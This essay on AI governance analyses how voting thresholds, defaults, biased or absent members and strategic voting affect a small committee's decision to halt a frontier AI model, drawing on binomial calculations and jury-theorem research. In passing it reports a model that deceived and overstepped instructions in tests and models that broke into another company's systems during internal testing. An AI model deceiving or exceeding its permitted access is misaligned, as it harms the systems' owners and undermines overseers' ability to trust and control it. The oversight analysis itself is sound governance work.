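# How composition and voting rules shape a small committee's decision to halt a frontier AI model

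## The decision to halt a frontier model and the bodies that can take it

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Few companies build such models. Two that do are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend. A recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. In tests, it was more likely than its predecessors to deceive and to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task, and OpenAI cancelled the release, as Jackson recounts in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026).

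The cancellation was a halt, which is a decision to stop a model's training, release, internal use or public service, temporarily or permanently. Such decisions usually fall to a few people who have incomplete evidence and a commercial reason to carry on. Who those people are and how they vote can affect both how likely they are to halt a model and how likely they are to be right. A voting rule that changes how likely they are to halt a model may not make their decisions more accurate.

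### What a halt stops and what it costs

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A developer can stop either process, save the model and resume later, so a halt of training is technically easy to reverse, although the developer cannot recover the lost time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company meant to release next, and an open-ended hold on its largest planned run. Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks that same summer. At the end of November, Anthropic also postponed pre-training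 its next model until at least January 2027, Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Postponing a run before it starts leaves no partly trained model, but rivals can still use the time to advance their own work.

A developer that halts a release loses revenue and customers. OpenAI's decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra became public the day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI keeps much of its investment, because it intends to build later versions on the same base model. A developer can reverse such a halt at any time by releasing the model. A release is harder to reverse, especially if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), because anyone may then have a copy.

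Developers also use their newest models internally to write code and do research, often well before the public sees them. Halting this use slows research, including safety research. A company can halt only part of its internal use and lift the halt in stages. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal testing. It then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI went through the affected workloads one at a time, and a significant number were still idle in mid-August. Anthropic is now trying out a short halt that needs no vote. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model to help improve its successors.

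Withdrawing a model from public service harms more businesses, because companies other than the developer may have built it into their products. The developer can switch the model back on quickly, but customers who have left may not return.

In each case, the halt is easier to undo than the harm it guards against may be. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can intervene before the consequences set in. That is a good reason to halt early and briefly when in doubt, but a weaker reason for a long halt at a single company, because that may give the lead to a less careful competitor.

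### False halts and missed halts

A committee can err by stopping a model that was safe enough to continue (a false halt) or by letting a model continue that it should have stopped (a missed halt).

Suppose a five-person committee votes on each release, and the company lowers the number of objections needed for a halt from three to one. The committee will halt more often, but its members know no more than before, so they will stop more harmless models as well as more dangerous ones. Whether the company benefits depends on how many models of each kind the committee reviews and how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to halt a harmless one. A committee that halted every release would never miss a dangerous model, but it would be a poor judge of which models are dangerous. Better information can sometimes reduce halts. If an alarming test result comes from a fault in the test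 and only one engineer knows this, a committee that hears from her will halt less often, and be right more often, than one that doesn't.

"Safe enough" also needs a standard. OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which OpenAI had set itself (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Anthropic has changed its standard. Until February 2026 it committed to keeping the risk from its own models at acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that commitment. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

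On this view, a company can be wrong to halt a model even when the model is risky. The argument is somewhat persuasive against a long halt of training at one leading developer, but weak against a two-week pause or the loss of one release. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

Outcomes sometimes show whether a decision was sound, but they expose missed halts far more readily than false ones. A model that a committee lets through may do visible harm, but nobody will learn what a halted model such as GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public use. A false halt therefore leaves almost no evidence unless the developer later releases the same model unchanged and no harm follows. A single outcome can also mislead, since a reckless decision may turn out well by luck.

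When outcomes cannot be observed, the next best test is whether the members shared what they knew and whether it affected the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a decision by whether the record shows that the people responsible disclosed the evidence, stated their uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. They also put less weight on the number of halts than on the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. In their account of the Hugging Face incident, engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, so the company already held part of the evidence for an earlier halt. This test is weaker than a known outcome, because a committee can draw out everything its members know and still be wrong.

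### Votes and members

A committee's threshold is the number of votes a decision needs, and its default is what happens if it does not reach that number. The default can matter as much as the threshold. In a committee of five with a threshold of four, three votes to halt a model are not enough if the default is to continue, but two votes against continuing are enough if the default is to stop. OpenAI uses a default of stopping in its internal monitoring. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, on-call staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

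In simultaneous voting, members vote at the same moment and see the votes only afterwards. In sequential voting, they vote one after another, and later voters know the earlier votes. Sequential voting allows herding, which means voting with earlier voters against one's own assessment. A member who herds adds a vote to the count but withholds what she knows. Votes can also be either advisory or binding, and the final decision-maker may disregard only advisory votes.

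A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could bias a member's judgment, and recusal is a member's withdrawal from a decision because of one. Recusal is awkward inside an AI company because the people who know a model best tend to own shares in the firm that built it. A strict rule could leave the committee with no one who understands the evidence. Some panels also include an industry representative, whose job is to speak for companies, often without a vote.

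### Who can order a halt

The power to halt a model can lie with a chief executive, a group of executives, a committee of the board, trustees from outside the company or a government. Many developers combine several of these. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. Anthropic has an outside trust that receives reports on its models' risks.

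At most laboratories, Rosenbacke and colleagues write, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Jackson believes that OpenAI probably made the right decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but that governments should assess models and make such decisions, because a company has strong financial reasons to release its best model. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Giving the decision to governments has limits, because a government can bind only the companies within its jurisdiction and may depend on the companies it regulates.

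### What twelve developers had put in writing

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) tried to assess how far developers have committed to limits on their own conduct. A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will find and handle catastrophic risks. The researchers scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after a 2024 international summit in Seoul against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% meant that the framework did not mention the point, and 100% meant that it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

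Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best provision of each of its peers would have scored 75%, so most of the provisions of a well-governed company already existed, though at different companies.

Stelling and colleagues found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three of the twelve companies. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, and Anthropic scored 25%. Anthropic's board received reports on risk but, as the researchers note, had no designated risk committee, so a strict count gives two companies. In most of the companies, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead, without enough challenge from the board. Only G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had a formal risk committee at management level, made up of four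 senior officers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as a source of advice, but the company's leadership could decide without it.

None of the twelve companies scored above 50% for a clear policy of stopping development when its safeguards fell short. OpenAI promised to halt development at a critical level of capability but did not address withdrawing a model already in service. Anthropic mentioned withdrawal only as a last resort, and xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down temporarily. Ten of the twelve scored 50% or more for describing how they make go/no-go decisions, but few had committed to a particular outcome or given anyone the power to overrule the decision.

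These scores measure documents, and a company may be stricter or laxer in practice than on paper. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying report on the model, although it had promised to share evaluation results. Another caveat is that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall.

The documents have changed since the assessment closed. The version of Anthropic's policy that the researchers scored required the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) lists two relevant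 amendments from April in its log of policy changes. One makes explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The other lets the outside trust request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, but does not give it the power to halt a model. OpenAI (2026) published an additional framework in May to show how it meets new rules in California and the European Union. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

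Conduct has not closely matched written policy. In February, Anthropic gave up its duty to pause, but it paused anyway in the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, considers the summer's pauses a good first step but wants predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Where the evidence on committees comes from

No frontier developer has published a record of votes on a halt. The public may learn that a company stopped a model, and sometimes why, but not who objected or whether anyone voted. Evidence on how membership and voting rules affect these decisions therefore has to come from other committees that decide, under uncertainty, whether something risky should go ahead.

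In jury experiments, researchers give volunteers private clues to a fact the researchers already know, so they can count the errors each voting rule produces. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote in public on new drugs. It changed the order of voting in 2007, and it discloses some of the members' financial ties. The US government's vaccine advisers recommend which vaccines people should get, and in 2025 the health secretary replaced all of them at once. Monitoring boards for clinical trials review results during a trial and can recommend stopping it, so their task is the closest to halting a model in training. NASA's managers decide whether a rocket is fit to fly. In the final poll before a launch, every station answers in turn, and a single "no-go" is enough to hold the countdown.

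## How threshold, default and bias change a five-member vote

Suppose a company gives five people the power to halt a model. Each member studies the evidence and votes once, choosing to halt with probability 0.8 if the model is misaligned and 0.2 if it is safe. For either kind of model, the members' votes are independent of one another. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real committee, so they and the percentages calculated from them are illustrative. They still show whether a change of rules or members makes each kind of error more or less likely, and roughly by how much.

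### The threshold

The number of votes to halt follows the binomial distribution, which also gives the number of heads in five tosses of a lopsided coin. If p is the chance that one member votes to halt, the chance that exactly j of the five do so is

P(j votes) = C(5, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of five. For exactly three votes against a misaligned model, this gives 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 0.205. A threshold of k stops the model whenever k or more members vote to halt, so the chance of a halt is the sum of these terms from j = k to j = 5.

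| Votes needed to halt | Misaligned models halted | Missed halts | False halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 67.2% | 0.03% |

Missed halts are shown as a percentage of misaligned models, and false halts as a percentage of safe models. No row has lower rates of both errors than another, because only better judgment reduces both. If each member were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, a three-vote rule would bring both errors below 1%. At 70%, both would rise to 16.3%.

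### The default

The table assumes that the model continues unless enough members vote to halt it. The company could instead stop the model unless enough members vote to release it. Requiring r votes to release is the same as requiring 6 − r votes to halt. For example, if release takes all five votes, one member can halt the model by voting no. This is equivalent to the most permissive halting rule in the table, which stops 67.2% of safe models.

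With a threshold of four, the committee misses 26.3% of misaligned models if the default is to continue, but 0.7% if the default is to stop. The default makes no difference only when the threshold is three and all five members vote.

Company lawyers use the same device deliberately. An opinion from the Delaware Courts describes a founder who agreed to consent to certain actions if a committee of all eight independent directors judged them to be in the corporation's best interests. All eight had to attend the meeting and vote unanimously, so any one director could leave the founder free to refuse. If each director had an independent 80% chance of supporting a sound proposal, all eight would support it only 16.8% of the time.

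### A single objector

A rule that lets any one member halt a model is a case of what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* mainly considers action rather than obstruction. In its main case, several people who all want what is best for everyone can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the value of the step with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The outcome then depends on the most optimistic person, however strongly the rest disagree.

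In their model, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value of the step is −1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one of five people makes this mistake is 58%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

The arithmetic is the same when each member can block a step instead of taking it, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. The most pessimistic estimate then decides the outcome, as it does in a committee where one vote is enough to halt a model. In an industry where every developer can release a model on its own judgment, the most optimistic estimate decides. If five developers each had an independent 20% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, the chance that at least one would release it would again be 67.2%.

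The curse can arise without selfishness or systematic bias, but it assumes that errors are at least partly independent, that each person can act alone, and that people follow their own estimates without allowing for their position. A member who knows that one vote is enough could require stronger evidence to object than she would if deciding alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stronger for a simple case where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad. If only one person can act, she should go ahead at any estimate above zero, but if four people can, each should wait for an estimate of about 1. A majority vote follows the median estimate, which limits the effect of outliers, and in their five-person example it comes close to the best possible result.

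Their remedy does not settle the case against letting one member force a halt, because in their model the harm from a mistake is only the amount by which the step's value falls below zero. Letting a badly misaligned AI model through may do far more harm than stopping a safe one. If so, too many halts may be better than too few.

### The best threshold

How many votes to require also depends on the prior, π, and the loss ratio, C. The prior is the probability, before anyone votes, that a model is misaligned. The loss ratio is the loss from a missed halt divided by the loss from a false one.

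Each vote to halt is four times as likely if the model is misaligned as if it is safe (0.8 against 0.2), so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of misalignment by four. Each vote to continue divides them by four. After k votes to halt and 5 − k to continue, the odds are

π / (1 − π) × 4²ᵏ⁻⁵

Halting is the cheaper choice when these odds, multiplied by C, exceed 1. The best threshold is therefore the smallest k for which

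4²ᵏ⁻⁵ > (1 − π) / (π × C)

One to five votes to halt give likelihood ratios of 1/64, 1/4, 4, 64 and 1,024. With a 10% prior that a halt is warranted, the committee should halt when the ratio exceeds 9/C, where C is how many times as bad a missed halt is as an unnecessary one. If the two errors are equally bad, the ratio must exceed 9, which takes four votes. If a missed halt is 20 times as bad, the ratio must exceed 0.45, which takes three votes. If it is 100 times as bad, the ratio must exceed 0.09, which takes two.

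The total costs over 1,000 models, of which 100 are misaligned, confirm the result. They are in units of one false halt.

| Votes needed to halt | Missed halts | False halts | Cost if C = 1 | Cost if C = 20 | Cost if C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 605 | 605 | 606 | 608 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 236 | 237 | 250 | 304 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 52 | 58 | 168 | 631 |
| 4 | 26.3 | 6 | 32 | 531 | 2,633 |
| 5 | 67.2 | 0.3 | 68 | 1,345 | 6,723 |

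When both kinds of error are equally bad, a simple majority is too quick to halt because nine in ten models are safe. A three-to-two vote to halt raises the probability of misalignment from 10% to only 31%, so the majority is still probably wrong. A four-to-one vote raises it to 88%.

List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, discusses a formula of Condorcet's in which the probability that a majority is right depends on the members' competence and the absolute margin between the two sides, whatever the size of the committee. Under this formula, a vote of 11 to 10 carries as much weight as one of 3 to 2. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984) derives the best special majority from the initial bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group.

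With a 10% prior probability that a model is misaligned, halting on one vote is the best rule if a missed halt is between 576 and 9,216 times as bad as a false one. Above that range, it is better to halt every model without a vote. Someone who believes that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe may well accept a ratio in the thousands. The prior matters just as much as the ratio. At a ratio of 100, the best threshold is two votes with a 10% prior, but three if only 1% of models are misaligned.

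The threshold should also vary with the kind of halt. Suppose a missed halt does 20 times as much harm as needlessly cancelling a release, and a two-week pause would prevent the same harm as cancelling but do only a tenth as much harm if it proved needless. A missed halt is then 200 times as harmful as a needless pause, so three members should have to agree to cancel but only two to pause.

Some evidence suggests that fitting the threshold to the costs reduces losses in practice. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026), 28 language models voted on whether to accept claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to factual questions. The researchers chose thresholds on half of the items and tested them on the other half, at several cost ratios. Thresholds fitted to the costs cut the average loss from 60.25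 under majority voting to 52.50 on the study's scale. Also allowing for the models' tendency to make the same mistakes cut it only a little further, to 50.77. But the researchers knew the right answers and set the costs themselves. A company deciding whether to halt a frontier model would have to guess both the prior and the costs, and people who want a release have an interest in guessing low.

### Members who always vote to continue

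If the threshold is again three and one of the five members votes to continue whatever the evidence, three of the other four must vote to halt. For a misaligned model, the chance of that is 81.9%, so missed halts rise from 5.8% to 18.1%. If a second member also votes to continue whatever the evidence, the remaining three must all vote to halt. The chance of that is only 51.2%, so missed halts rise to 48.8%.

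False halts fall at the same time, from 5.8% to 2.7% and then to 0.8%. A company that looked only at its false halts might conclude that the new members had improved the committee. It would be right in one situation, when the errors cost the same and the prior is 10%. Three votes is then too low a threshold for five unbiased members, so one biased member lowers the cost per 1,000 models from 58 to 43. Requiring four votes from five unbiased members would lower it to 32. At a cost ratio of 20, the first biased member raises the cost from 168 to 386, and the second raises it to 983.

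Few people are this rigid. Suppose the biased member leans towards continuing but still responds to evidence, voting to halt 60% of the time if the model is misaligned and 10% if it is safe. Missed halts then rise only to 8.9%. A member who always votes to halt has the opposite effect to one who never does. Missed halts fall to 2.7% and false ones rise to 18.1%. The FDA's drug panels offer the best data on how far financial ties move actual votes.

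If the company knows about the bias, it can lower the threshold. With one member who always votes to continue, a threshold of two gives 2.7% missed halts and 18.1% false halts. At a cost ratio of 20, this reduces the cost from 386 to 217. The cost is still above the 168 for five honest members, because the committee lacks the information a fifth honest vote would provide.

A more refined rule gives members unequal votes. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) shows that the ideal rule weights each member by how informative her vote is about the true state, so someone who always votes the same way gets a weight of zero. In one of its examples, three members are right 80% of the time and two are right 65% of the time, and the ideal rule gives the weaker two about half a vote each. The committee is then right 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0%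 under simple majority. A gain this small hardly justifies a quarrel over who deserves half a vote, and keeping out members who ignore the evidence helps much more.

### Recusal and absence

An absent member has the same effect as one who always votes to continue, if the threshold stays at three and the default is to continue. One absence raises the rate of missed halts to 18.1%, and two raise it to 48.8%.

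Justice Antonin Scalia explained in a memo that a US Supreme Court justice who withdraws from a case in effect votes against the party seeking to overturn a ruling, because that party still needs five votes. The memo is quoted in the John Locke Foundation's *Before they vote to involuntarily disqualify two of their fellow justices* (2021). In a 1993 statement on recusal, justices of the Court made a similar point about choosing cases. When one justice withdraws, the four votes needed to take a case must come from eight justices instead of nine.

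Recusing a conflicted member can therefore leave missed halts unchanged or even increase them. If the company recuses a member who would always have voted to continue and leaves the threshold at three, nothing changes, and missed halts stay at 18.1%. If it recuses a member who only leans towards continuing, with the threshold still at three, missed halts rise from 8.9% to 18.1%. Recusal helps only if the company also finds a replacement or adjusts the threshold.

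One adjustment is to require a majority of those present. This is the default for boards under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, according to ACC's *Board Governance in Times of Change and Disruption* (2025), a handout for company lawyers. It does not help when one member is missing, because a majority of four is still three. When two are missing, a majority of three is two, and missed halts and false halts each come to 10.4%. Read literally, however, the rule counts a recused member who stays in the room as present. If two recused members stay for the vote, the threshold remains at three and the other three must be unanimous.

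Low attendance can also concentrate power. Delaware's default quorum for a board committee is a majority of its serving members, and a company may lower it to a third, as the National Law Review's *Are Alternate Committee Members “Then Serving”?* explains. Under the default, three members of a five-member committee can meet, and two of them can decide. With the lowest quorum, two members can meet, but both must agree, and they would miss 36% of misaligned models.

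Alternates are a better solution. The Delaware Code lets a board name alternate members in advance to replace anyone absent or disqualified. An alternate who is as well informed as the absent member restores the original 5.8% error rate, but such a person may be hard to find inside an AI company. Reversing the default also works, because an absence then counts towards a halt and no member can protect a release by staying away. If release takes three votes and one member is absent, missed halts fall to 2.7% and false halts rise to 18.1%.

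These figures leave out what an absent member would have said. A Delaware court held in 1915 that directors must attend in person so that each has the benefit of "not only the vote, but the voice" of the others. If the absent member is the only engineer who knows that a test was faulty, the others may vote without learning of the fault.

### More members, same evidence

The classic argument for a larger committee is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when members judge independently, are equally competent and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Under those conditions, the larger an odd-sized group is, the more likely its majority is to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. In the example, one member is right 80% of the time, a majority of five 94.2% and a majority of nine 98.0%.

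Condorcet's jury theorem and the unilateralist's curse start from similar individual errors but reach opposite conclusions, because a majority vote lets errors cancel out, whereas a one-vote rule acts on the most extreme error. The theorem's conclusion depends on its assumptions, however. If deceptive evidence makes each member right only 40% of the time, a majority of five will be right 31.7% of the time, and adding members makes it worse.

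Independence is the harder assumption to meet. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists what voters usually have in common, including evidence, concepts, methods and working conditions. If any of these misleads one member, it will probably mislead the others.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyses votes in which every member relies on the same body of evidence, such as a company's report on its own AI model. In the paper's jury model, a member can err because the evidence is misleading or because they misread it. A larger group is better at outvoting misreadings, since different people misread in different ways, but it cannot correct misleading evidence. As the group grows, its accuracy therefore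 approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Suppose the company's report points to the truth 90% of the time, and each of the five members reads it correctly 87.5% of the time. Each member is then right 80% of the time, as before.

| Members voting by majority | Right, if independent | Right, if all use one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 88.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.8% |
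| No limit | 100% | 90% |

Most of the benefit is gone by the fifth member, and the next four add about one percentage point.

A unanimous vote is also weaker evidence when all the members rely on the same report. With independent members and a 10% prior, five votes to halt raise the probability of misalignment to 99.1%. With the shared report, they raise it to just under 50%, and even a thousand votes could not push it past 50%. A report that is right 90% of the time can multiply the odds by nine at most, which turns odds of one to nine into even odds. A unanimous vote to continue leaves a 1.2% chance that the model is misaligned, compared with 0.01% if the members were independent. If a missed halt is 100 times as harmful as a false one, a 1.2% chance is enough to justify a halt, so no vote could justify continuing unless the committee had better evidence.

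Dietrich and List think that most juries and many expert panels resemble this model more than Condorcet's. Li and Hai found large overlaps in the errors of AI judges too. They estimated how far the errors of their language models had a common source, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that two judges are in effect copies. Openly downloadable models from different families averaged about 0.6. At that level, a majority vote among judges who are each right 80% of the time would be wrong about 14% of the time even with unlimited judges, which is worse than five independent judges would do. Asking the same model several times gave a median of 1.00, and a majority of three such answers was hardly better than one. Human experts may overlap less than language models do, but there is little reason to assume that committee members from one company, trained in the same methods and reading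 the same report, err independently.

A company that wants a more accurate committee should therefore look for separate evidence before adding members. Three members who are each right 80% of the time, each relying on a test of the model by a different team, would reach the right decision 89.6% of the time. That is better than five members who share one report and almost as good as nine who do.

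## What jury experiments show about unanimity, majority and veto rules

Committee members who all want the right decision may still have good reason to vote against their own evidence, which economists call strategic voting. It weakens the protection that a unanimity rule seems to give, whether the rule is meant to prevent false halts or missed ones. Most of the theory and experiments concern juries, which must convict or acquit on partial evidence, but the reasoning also applies to a committee deciding whether to halt a model.

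### When a vote is decisive

Suppose that a committee can halt a model only if all five members agree, and that each member's evidence points to the truth 80% of the time. The model is as likely to be misaligned as safe, and a missed halt is as bad as a false one. (The results are the same if the prior probability of misalignment is 10% and a missed halt is nine times as bad as a false one.) One member's evidence suggests that the model is safe, and she has to decide how to vote.

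Her vote changes the outcome only if the other four all vote to halt, because a single vote to continue keeps the model running. She can therefore decide as if all four had voted to halt. If they follow their evidence, their votes reflect four alarming findings against her one reassuring finding, which turns even odds of misalignment into 64 to 1. So she should vote to halt despite her own evidence.

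Her colleagues can reason in the same way, however. If everyone with reassuring evidence voted to halt, a vote to halt would reveal nothing, and she would do better to go back to her own evidence. The stable outcome lies in between. It is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone. Members with alarming evidence always vote to halt, and members with reassuring evidence do so with a probability α that leaves them indifferent between the two votes:

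0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2α)⁴ = 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8α)⁴

The left side is the chance, if the model is misaligned, that her finding is reassuring and the other four vote to halt. The right side is the same chance if the model is safe. The solution is α = 0.555, so members with reassuring evidence vote to halt more often than not.

Majority rule creates no such pressure in this example, because a member's vote is decisive only when the other four split two against two. Their votes then cancel out, so she decides on her own evidence.

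### Unanimity to halt and unanimity to release

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (*Convicting the Innocent*, 1998) used this reasoning to challenge the common belief that unanimous verdicts protect innocent defendants. In their model, unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may convict more innocent people than a smaller one. A wide range of other rules, including simple majority, leads to lower rates of both errors.

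If halting a model takes the place of convicting a defendant, the five-member committee makes these errors:

| Rule | Missed halts, if members follow their evidence | False halts, if members follow their evidence | Missed halts, if members vote strategically | False halts, if members vote strategically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree to halt | 67.2% | 0.03% | 37.2% | 11.1% |
| Simple majority | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
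| All five must agree to release | 0.03% | 67.2% | 11.1% | 37.2% |

Requiring unanimity to halt can backfire for a company that fears stopping harmless models. If committee members vote strategically, the company will stop nearly twice as many harmless models as it would under majority rule, and it will also miss more than a third of the misaligned ones.

The last row matters more for safety. Letting any one member block a release can be less safe than majority rule, even though it looks like the most cautious rule. A member with alarming evidence knows that her objection changes the outcome only if the other four would approve the release, and she may conclude that four colleagues are more likely to be right than she is. If all the members reason this way, the committee releases 11.1% of misaligned models, compared with 5.8% under majority rule.

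Which rule misses fewer misaligned models depends on the size of the committee. A three-member committee would miss 7.9% of them if release required unanimity and 10.4% under majority rule. With nine members, the figures would be 13.2% under unanimity and 2.0% under majority rule.

The stakes affect it even more. If the prior is 10% and a missed halt is 100 times as bad as a false one, members with alarming evidence vote to release only 15% of the time, and the five-member committee misses 0.3% of misaligned models but stops 60% of safe ones. Once a missed halt is more than 576 times as bad, one vote should be enough for a halt, and no member has a reason to suppress an alarming finding. The case against a unanimous release rule is therefore strongest for moderate risks and weak for catastrophic ones, provided that members take the catastrophe seriously.

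### Talking before the vote

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model leaves out the discussion that real jurors have before they vote. Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000), adds two features of real trials to the model, one at a time: the possibility of a mistrial and limited communication among jurors. With either addition, there are general conditions under which jurors do best by voting according to their evidence, and unanimity then performs better than any other rule.

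A non-binding straw poll shows how communication helps. Suppose each of the five members first reports whether her evidence is alarming, and all agree to follow the majority of the reports in the binding vote. Nobody gains by lying, since everyone wants the same outcome and a false report can only make the group's information worse. The binding vote is then always unanimous, and the error rates are 5.8%, as under majority rule, whatever the formal threshold.

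This depends on the members weighing the two errors similarly. Suppose release requires unanimity, and one cautious member will block it if two of the five findings are alarming. An engineer keener on release would accept two alarming findings, but not three. If she holds one of exactly two alarming findings, reporting it will block the release, so she has a reason to keep quiet. The veto thus gives less cautious members a motive to withhold the evidence that would lead the cautious member to use it. Feddersen and the economist David Austen-Smith later found that honest reporting is especially hard to sustain when members hold vetoes and do not know one another's preferences. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

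Coughlan's other addition, the mistrial, helps because a jury that fails to agree does not have to acquit. Jurors can vote on the evidence, and if they disagree, the case is retried. An AI company could copy this by ordering more tests whenever its committee is divided. But the theory assumes that a mistrial does no harm, and the committee may have to vote many times before it agrees. In the meantime the company must either run the model or hold it back, so it still needs a default for divided votes.

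### What volunteers did

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. Each volunteer received a private clue that was right 70% of the time, and the group then chose between two options representing conviction and acquittal. The researchers compared majority rule with unanimity, and ran each with and without a straw poll.

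Many volunteers voted strategically. Under unanimity, a large fraction of those whose clue pointed to innocence voted to convict anyway. In the theoretical equilibrium for clues of this accuracy, they would do so 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six.

The group decisions fitted the theory less well. Contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction, unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule did. Part of the reason may be that a unanimous conviction needs every vote, so small departures from the equilibrium multiply. If members of a six-person group who see a clue pointing to innocence vote to convict half the time instead of 65%, the rate of wrongful convictions falls from 18.6% to 7.5%, and the share of guilty defendants acquitted rises from 48% to 62%.

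A real committee that must be unanimous to release a model would therefore probably fall between the two halves of the table. Some members would suppress their doubts, but fewer than the theory implies. The committee would miss fewer than 11.1% of misaligned models and stop more than 37.2% of safe ones. This partly supports the rule for anyone who cares mainly about missed halts, but it depends on members reasoning less shrewdly than they could.

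Letting the volunteers communicate improved the groups' use of their clues. A straw poll is close to the minimum of discussion, since members learn how the others lean but not why. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) let groups of nine exchange messages freely before voting. They compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity. In some groups everyone earned the same reward for the right answer, and in others the members' interests conflicted.

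Without discussion, the three rules gave clearly different results, roughly as the theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and improved decisions under every rule. The volunteers mostly messaged the whole group and told the truth about their clues. They were more open than the theory predicts, since discussion reduced the differences between the rules even where conflicting interests should have kept them large.

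This is the most useful result in the jury literature for designing a halt committee. If members pool what they know, the choice between a threshold of three votes and one of five matters much less, and a company would do better to spend its effort on the discussion. But the finding holds only when members can communicate easily. In a later experiment in which volunteers had to pay to communicate, the differences between the rules returned, and communication stayed high only under a rule that required consensus. Adding an expert increased communication but did not always improve decisions. In an AI company, the obvious obstacle to communication is time, because a committee may have an afternoon to read hundreds of pages of test results before a planned release.

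### A veto that is separate from a "no"

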